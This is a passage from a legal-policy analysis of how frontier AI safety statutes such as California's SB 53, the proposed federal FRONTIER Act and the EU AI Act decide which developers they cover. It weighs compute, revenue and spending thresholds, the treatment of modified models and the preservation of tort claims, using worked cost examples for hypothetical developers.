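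SB 53's lighter duties fit the veto message better than SB 1047's did. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure and omits SB 1047's duty of care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". But a law that demands less from the firms it covers also does less to suggest that other developers are safe.

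### Whether size tracks danger

The simplest argument for the limit is that bigger developers are more dangerous. This argument combines two measures of size, training compute and revenue. Compute is still a useful guide to what a general-purpose model can do, though less so than in 2024. Revenue is a much poorer guide. A's revenue is 125 times B's, but A's model took only 1.5 times as much compute to train, and there is no reason to think it is 125 times as dangerous.

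Revenue gives some idea of how many people depend on a developer, at least if they pay to use its models. A fault that harms one user in a million would harm 200 people if the developer had 200 million users, but one person if it had 1 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that an attack on a widely used model could disrupt businesses across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities.

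The number of customers matters less for deliberate misuse, because one person with a good virus-design model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer that gives its weights away can also have millions of users and no revenue. The acts address catastrophes from a single incident, such as a biological weapon or an attack by an unsupervised model, so a revenue threshold suits them less well than it would suit a law about ordinary accidents.

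### Fixed costs

Writing a safety framework and keeping it up to date costs money even for a very small developer, and A can spread that cost over far more revenue than B can. This is a better argument, but AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls estimates of such costs "notoriously unreliable", and there seems to be no sound estimate for SB 53.

A rough substitute comes from another California bill, AB 1018, on automated decisions. The State Controller's Office expected to spend $3,553,000 on compliance from 2025 to 2028, including five to seven information security staff at the start, according to AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*. AEI is a think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation, but the estimate is the Controller's. If it covers three years, the cost is about $1.2 million a year. An AI company's costs under SB 53 could be quite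 different, so the figure only illustrates how a fixed cost behaves:

| Developer | Revenue | $1.2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | 0.024% |
| A developer at the line SB 53 finally adopted | $500 million | 0.24% |
| A developer at the line from July 2025 | $100 million | 1.2% |
| B | $40 million | 3% |

A year's compliance would cost B 3% of its revenue, which is a real burden, but only about 0.4% of the $280 million it spent on computing to train its model. Anyone who can train a frontier model can probably afford to write a framework for it. Cost is a much stronger reason to exempt C, which would use up 60% of its remaining cash in a year, and stronger still for D, which has no revenue. But the acts already exclude C and D because they use too little compute, so the revenue threshold helps companies like B, which need the help least.

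The cost of complying also depends on the duty. For the short transparency report, B has to publish only a few facts that it would normally publish anyway, so fixed costs are no reason to excuse B from it. SB 53's two tiers reflect this difference.

### Scarce experts and early warnings

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators and regulators will be short of time and technical skill for years, and should focus what they have on the leading developers. If a state received 300 frameworks, its few experts might not read any of them well. This is a good reason to closely supervise only a few firms, but it doesn't show that those should be the richest ones. An office with five experts might learn more from examining D's biology model than from examining a sixth general chatbot.

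The shortage also has little to do with negligence law. The plant owner's lawyers find and pay their own experts, so the lawsuit takes up none of the regulator's time. (They may struggle to find independent ones, but a size limit wouldn't help with that.)

A related argument is that new dangers appear first in the most capable models. If developer A reports in January that its model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have a few months to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same. Hospitals learn much less from a report by the tenth developer to reach that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan think helping the public and officials understand such risks is arguably the main purpose of frontier regulation for now.

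This is probably the best reason for limiting disclosure duties, and it supports a threshold based on compute. Specialised fields are an important exception because they have their own frontiers. The Arc Institute's Evo models are an example from biology.

The argument also gives little support to the revenue threshold. If a company like Z.ai, with little revenue and a lot of capital, developed a dangerous capability first, SB 53 wouldn't require its transparency report to mention the danger.

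### Protecting start-ups

Exempting start-ups should protect competition if compliance is expensive, because the expense could entrench the companies that can already afford it. But based on the figures above, a start-up that wants to compete with A's largest model needs at least $140 million for computing, so $1.2 million a year for paperwork is unlikely to stop it. The argument is stronger for developers well behind the frontier, which have much smaller budgets.

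It is a poor reason to relax the duty of care. Suppose C has a rival that also makes a security model. The rival pays $150,000 to test its model, while C skips the test and charges less. If small developers were not liable for harm they caused carelessly, C would have an advantage over its more careful competitor. By contrast, exempting both companies from filing a framework gives neither an advantage.

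Anthropic used similar reasoning in its letter to the committee about SB 53. It wrote that without the bill, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Small developers can face the same pressure.

### Regulating the firm and not the model

The revenue threshold is a crude version of an idea that Ball and Ramakrishnan defend more carefully. They argue that a law's coverage should depend mainly on the developer, and give the example of a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

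One reason is that a compute threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini was much smaller than the leading models of its time but beat many of them at coding and mathematics, because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. Those who give this reason think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI, whatever the size of each model.

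Some dangers don't come from a single model either. A foreign government might steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security systems. In another of their examples, a company has a highly capable AI agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the two together might be.

They compare frontier AI with banking. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so approving each drug makes sense. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it makes a mistake, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI company that constantly changes its models, safeguards and software looks more like the bank.

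Their spending line also works better than revenue for a well-funded start-up. Suppose a company has $40 million in revenue and spends $1.2 billion of investors' money on AI research in a year. SB 53 would give it only the basic duties even if it trained a frontier model, while the spending line would give it the full duties. If a retail chain bought B, the chain's sales would make B a large developer under SB 53 but would not count toward the spending line. B would stay below that line unless it spent another $720 million on top of what it spends on computing.

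A company might split itself into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot, since so few firms are at the frontier, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one.

They take another objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, a law that covers only the largest firms would miss most of the risk. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how the state should regulate those developers. If there were only a few, the state might write separate rules for them. Otherwise it might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident that society should spend heavily on protecting power grids and other important systems.

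Their admission means that their argument can't justify leaving C and D without any duties. It doesn't undermine their case for supervising large developers, because the most advanced systems would still need watching.

### Banks, platforms and injury logs

Size thresholds are common in other areas of regulation. Bommasani and colleagues mention American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more strictly. A smaller bank still has to hold capital against losses and let government examiners inspect its books. A customer who slips on its wet floor can also sue it for negligence.

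Even with those general duties, the threshold can be in the wrong place. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank regulation from $50 billion to $250 billion, the same fivefold increase as SB 53's. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. The federal government treated the failure as a threat to the whole banking system and protected all the bank's depositors.

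The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for an independent audit every year. A small website that hosts other people's posts has neither duty, but it must give people a way to report illegal content. A site that knows about such content and doesn't promptly remove it can lose its protection from liability.

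Workplace safety law is a closer parallel to the AI case. The California experts note that American businesses with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping logs of workplace injuries. These businesses must still keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and they must report a worker's death.

These laws place extra duties on large firms and a general set of duties on everyone else. The AI statutes require much less of everyone else. B must make a basic report and report incidents, but C and D have no safety duties under the acts, so almost all their safety duties come from negligence law. The comparisons therefore support heavier duties for A much better than they support having no statutory duties for D.

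### Why care is different from paperwork

A size limit is easier to defend for reports and audits than for the duty not to cause harm carelessly. Part of the reason is that negligence law already adjusts to the risk. Under the Hand formula, D already doesn't have to pay for a $4 million monitoring team like A's, so exempting D from negligence law wouldn't save it that money. The exemption would excuse D only from precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Exempting C would save it $150,000 on a test but add $400,000 to other people's expected losses.

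A reporting duty has no such test. If the law requires a framework, the developer must write one even if the benefit to the public is tiny. The legislature has to weigh the burden against the benefit in advance, without knowing much about each developer, and a size threshold is an easy but inaccurate way to do so.

SB 1047 does not contradict this, even though it limited a duty of care by size, because its savings clause left everyone's ordinary duty in place. The size limit applied to the attorney general's power to enforce that duty before an accident, and to the audits and protocols that went with it. A state with few lawyers and experts could sensibly reserve that kind of enforcement for the largest models.

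Juries don't apply the formula perfectly, and defending against even a weak claim is expensive for a small developer. These are good reasons to make the standard clearer, but not to excuse a developer that was careless.

A more serious objection is that the distinction relies on negligence law where it works worst. A legislature excuses C from reports and audits partly because C is small, and C still owes reasonable care. But C can't pay for most of the harm it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to test its model. A has billions of dollars to lose, so it has a much stronger reason to be careful even without a statute. On this view, the state should inspect C more closely than A.

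The objection is right about incentives, but it doesn't follow that C should have all of A's duties. The full set would cost C $1.2 million a year, eight times as much as the test, and SB 53 doesn't specify which tests even A must run. C could spend most of its remaining money describing its precautions and still publish a model that nobody had tested for attacks on factories. A cheaper duty aimed at that danger would do more good.

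Still, a legislature can't justify exempting poor developers just by pointing out that their victims can sue, because C's victims would recover about one cent on the dollar.

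## Choosing a coverage rule for a new statute

Suppose a legislator wants a statute that would have made C test its model without making D hire a compliance department. She could borrow from several recent proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bipartisan federal bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In November, Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Congress has passed none of these, but the European Union has had a coverage rule in force since August 2025.

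The drafter has to choose what triggers coverage, whether to have tiers, who is responsible for a modified model, who can change the threshold, and what happens to existing tort claims.

### The trigger

Schiff's press release says his bill is for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, but the most advanced development isn't always the most dangerous. A trigger based on compute covers the most advanced general-purpose models but can miss D's biology model, however dangerous it is.

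Most drafters start with compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and would add tests of what a model can do. It suggests judging a definition by whether it tracks risk, resists evasion, is clear and can adapt. Compute is a clear measure, but it tracks risk poorly, at least for specialised models.

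The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 operations, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that is about $14 million of computing, compared with $140 million for the American threshold. Anthropic's draft also used 10^25. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the venture capitalist David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

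Sacks is right about the direction. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the price of a training run of 10^26 operations will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 rate, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $3 million, and C could train its own 10^26 model from scratch for less than the $42 million it spent on fine-tuning.

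"Most of Silicon Valley" is a stretch, though. Few start-ups train large models. One that fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens uses

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 6 × 10^21

operations, less than a thousandth of 10^25. A 10^25 line would reach that start-up only if the statute added in the compute that somebody else had used on the original model. A clear rule on modified models would therefore answer much of Sacks's objection without moving the line.

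A spending test measures the firm, so cheaper training runs don't automatically bring in smaller companies. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, then uses spending to identify the developers with heavier duties. Over the past 36 months, a "large" frontier developer has both spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue.

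Requiring both creates a gap, because a laboratory that has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing stays in the lowest tier. The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the $1 billion threshold could cross it by hiring safety testers. Its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would leave out a retail chain that bought B directly. The state acts avoid that mistake by covering direct control too.

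A third option is to regulate each model according to its test results. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. D's model could then rank as high as A's.

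Coverage based on test results tracks danger better than the other available rules. But test results come too late for duties that apply during training, and a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to test unless the statute requires everyone in some wider group to do so. The drafter therefore still needs a simple first filter to decide who must test.

### A lower line for biological models

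President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had such a filter. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

D used 2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times the biological threshold of 10^23. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 would exceed the threshold by a similar margin. But 10^23 operations cost about $140,000 at the assumed prices, so the threshold would also cover university groups whose models design better enzymes for washing powder.

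Whether that is acceptable depends on what they would owe. On the earlier figures, a specialist's check for dangerous viruses costs D $3,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. Suppose the statute required the same check from every developer above 10^23, and that the check was useless for some of them because their models had nothing to do with viruses. The rule would still pay for itself as long as at least three in ten of the models were like D's, since

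0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000

A drafter could improve those odds by basing coverage on training data as well as compute. A statute could require the check only if the data included sequences from viruses that infect people (Evo 2's didn't), or if someone added them later. Developers usually know what is in their training data, so this rule would be fairly easy to apply. But it wouldn't cover a model that learned something dangerous from harmless-looking sequences.

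The FRONTIER Act covers an "entity", which may not include D's five members. New York's definition of a "person" is safer.

### Tiers

The EU has two tiers. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from part of this. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said the lower tier starts at roughly 10^23 operations, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. D's model can't generate any of these, so D would probably have no duties under either tier.

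The original FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every frontier developer would have to report safety incidents and publish a transparency report covering its models' capabilities and risk assessments. That is more than B owes under the state acts. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

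Tiers let a drafter impose each duty only on the developers for which it is worthwhile. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) applies the same idea to audits. It recommends a basic level of audit for frontier AI generally and a more searching one, which relies less on the company's own statements, for developers closest to the state of the art.

The obvious cost is complexity. Each new tier gives companies another line to argue about, and a reason to stay just below it.

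Incident reporting belongs in the widest tier, because D would have almost nothing to do unless something went wrong. John Bailey argues more generally in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes the act as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. If evidence is the aim, a state should want some from developers unlike A, because it would learn little about virus design from chatbot companies alone.

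But a statute can cover many companies and still require little of them. Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought its requirements were too weak. The draft would have required outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to consider the harm of blocking it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

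Sacks and Calvin can both be right. A drafter could address Sacks's complaint by giving small developers one or two duties that cost little to meet, and Calvin's by giving the government more power over A.

### Modified models

The original FRONTIER Act leaves C's position as unclear as the state acts do, because it defines a frontier developer in nearly the same words as the Illinois act.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines are much clearer. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they don't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the changes.

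C added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that had taken 8 × 10^25:

3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%

So C would be a provider. Since the original model took more than 10^25 operations to train, C would apparently have the heavier duties too. Cursor is an even clearer case, because on the earlier estimate it used three times as much compute as the original model's developer did.

Oddly, C would have had no duties under this rule if it had added the same 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that had taken 10^26, because its share would have been 30%. Yet the finished model would probably have been more capable. A rule based on a fraction also misses dangerous changes that need little compute, such as stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, which may take less than a thousandth of the original compute.

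The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would apply to every version made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, regardless of compute. It would also apply to models that someone later trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so distillation would not be a way around the order.

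But the order would bind only the original developer, related companies and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. If C had downloaded A's weights a year earlier and had no dealings with A, the order's terms could cover C's model, but it would be unclear whether the order bound C.

Basing a duty to test on the modification's purpose makes more sense. A statute could require a test from anyone who trains a model specifically to find security flaws and then publishes it, however much compute they added. The statute would cover C but not a start-up that taught the same model to answer tax questions. A developer can be vague about its purpose, though, so the statute would also need to cover modifications that the developer knows have greatly improved a dangerous skill.

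### Who can move the line

LawAI expects numerical thresholds to go out of date as hardware and algorithms improve. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 feared that an outdated threshold would cover routine work and miss smaller, efficiently trained models.

California's SB 53 assigns the Department of Technology the job of keeping the statute's definitions current, with the first annual report due by January 1, 2027. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources.

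The department has to weigh:

- comparable thresholds in federal and international rules
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the act will cover it
- how complicated that question is
- whether outsiders can check the answer

These instructions give the department a good opportunity to recommend replacing the revenue threshold with a spending threshold, since B has $280 million to spend on one training run, which is ample by most people's standards. The instructions are much less helpful for C and D because they focus the definitions on the frontier and don't require the department to consider whether models behind it have become dangerous. The department could still raise the subject, but the legislature would have to act on it.

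Leaving the decision to legislators protects developers from sudden changes, but it is slow. The estimates in the earlier section put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in hacking skills, which is less than the time between the department's reports.

The original FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department change the thresholds, but only by raising them. The bill would require the official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But if a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could do what used to take 10^26, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. Allowing only increases protects start-ups from a regulator who wants more to regulate, but better algorithms are making dangerous capabilities possible with less computation.

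The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the law addresses. This is probably the best of the existing procedures. Its main limit is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it couldn't reach D.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate firms, partly because they doubt that regulators can keep model-based criteria up to date. Brundage and colleagues suggest another solution, although they weren't drafting a statute. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 would qualify today without anyone having to amend a numerical threshold.

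This definition suits audits, but it would work badly as the only trigger for a safety duty. A model that could help someone attack a factory last year can still do so after it has fallen 13 months behind the frontier. Developers also keep their best models private for a while, so a trailing developer might not know how far behind it is.

### Existing tort claims

The drafter of a statute that covers only some developers should say what that limit means for everyone else. The federal bills show how much the wording can matter.

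The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. The bill exempts "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, so an ordinary negligence claim against C should survive.

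But it doesn't mention tort law or the common law, and it blocks any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in those areas. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state medical device "requirements" that differ from federal ones also blocked negligence claims against a manufacturer. The plant owner's claim that C should have tested its model would probably survive. A claim that A should have warned the public about a catastrophic danger is more likely to be blocked, because A could argue that it is a state disclosure rule. A's argument would be stronger if a court announced a duty to warn that applied specifically to AI developers.

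The bill could also stop states from covering the developers that Congress left out. Federal duties would start at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state incident-reporting rules covers safety incidents involving any AI model, so neither California nor federal law would require C to report a safety incident. The ban on disclosure rules may be narrower, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. A state could argue that this ban doesn't cover D's model, because D isn't a frontier developer and its model isn't a frontier model.

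A developer that satisfied the bill could still be negligent. The licensed verifier would check whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose developer A's model brings $10 billion in benefits and $100 million in expected harm, and a $4 million precaution would halve that harm. The model would pass easily without the precaution, but A would be negligent under the Hand formula for omitting it, because it would prevent $50 million in expected harm.

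If the verifier had also been careless, victims of a catastrophe could not sue it for negligence. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from suit over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who had lost only property would have no claim against the verifier.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft would have overridden state laws in the same three areas but spared child-safety and civil-rights laws. Hashim adds that it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. As he describes it, that provision does not cover compensation, so the plant owner might lose the chance of a court order against a dangerous model but could still ask for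 damages. After the criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI argued in a commentary that Congress shouldn't pass it, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that paired a federal duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws. Under that draft, C could make the same argument that SB 1047 would have supported, and there would be no savings clause unless the drafters added one.

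Also in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that left states free to do more. By December the main bills had moved toward this approach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would add to tort law by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule would help the plant owner if C's model attacked the food plants without anyone asking it to, provided the final bill covered developers like C.

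A drafter who wants to leave negligence law as it is can do so in a few lines. Dean Ball's draft federal statute is a useful model because its findings name the common law among the general laws that states should keep (Ball would still give developers one national set of rules on training and release). Something like this would do:

> This Act neither creates nor removes a duty of care for any person it does not cover. Falling outside this Act is not evidence that a person took reasonable care. Nothing in this Act limits a claim or remedy under other law, including the common law.

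The first sentence stops C from arguing that the legislature excused it, and stops the plant owner from claiming that C broke a statute that never applied to it. The second addresses the weaker argument that a jury should treat C's exemption as a sign that its model was safe. C could still show that its model was low-risk, and the plant owner could still use A's published framework to show what careful developers do.

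Such a clause can't make C able to pay. If the drafter thinks negligence law gives C too little reason to test, she has to add a duty.

### Five designs compared

The table applies five designs to the four developers. "Full duties" means a framework, regular reports and the staff to produce them. Their cost is the illustrative $1.2 million a year used earlier, which excludes audits. The table assumes that A spends $2 billion a year on AI, that D's training data included viruses that infect people, and that all four offer their models in Europe.

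The last design combines three rules. A developer that has itself used more than 10^26 operations and spends over $100 million a year on AI has full duties and must have its models tested for hacking skills. Anyone who publishes a model specially trained to find security flaws must run the same hacking test, which costs $150,000. Developers of biology models above 10^23 operations must run the $3,000 virus check if their data includes viruses that infect people. All of these developers must report serious incidents.

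| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state acts | Full duties, $1.2 million a year | Short report and incident reports, almost no cost | Unsettled; probably nothing in California and New York | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Heavier tier, perhaps $1.2 million a year | Heavier tier, perhaps $1.2 million a year | Heavier tier for its own changes, so probably less | Probably nothing |
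| Original FRONTIER Act | Large tier: full duties plus an audit | Lowest tier: report and incident reports, plus the cost of any risk assessment | Unsettled | Nothing |
| Full duties for everyone above 10^25 operations | $1.2 million a year | $1.2 million a year | $1.2 million a year, 60% of its cash | Nothing |
| The combination | $1.2 million a year plus $150,000 per model | $1.2 million a year plus $150,000 per model | $150,000 per model | $3,000 per model |

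Only the combination covers D. The 10^25 line covers C, but C would have to pay for a framework instead of a test. B is worse off under the combination than under the state acts, but its first-year bill of $1.35 million is about half a percent of its training spending, which seems fair for a company that has built a frontier model.

The combination includes a spending line because training may be cheaper by 2029. If a 10^26 training run costs $31 million that year, a company could cross the compute line on a much smaller budget than B's. That company wouldn't need a framework, but if it had built a model for finding security flaws, it would still have to test that model.

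A duty to test also needs a penalty that works on a company with $2 million. C saves $150,000 by skipping the test and adds only $4,000 to its expected liability, so it comes out $146,000 ahead. If the state catches half of the developers that don't test, the fine has to be more than

$146,000 ÷ 0.5 = $292,000

C can pay that, because the state can collect it before any harm occurs. It couldn't pay the $200 million afterwards. But if the state catches only one violator in twenty, the fine has to exceed $2.9 million, which is more than C has.

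So the statute should make a missing test easy to spot. It could require C to publish a short summary of the test, without dangerous details, alongside the weights. Anyone who visited the download page could then see whether C had complied.

That still wouldn't help with an anonymous person who retrains GLM-5.3 and uploads the result, since the state would have nobody to fine. A drafter could ask the websites that host models to require the summary before they accept an upload. These sites are fewer and easier to find than the uploaders, but a determined uploader could use a site abroad.
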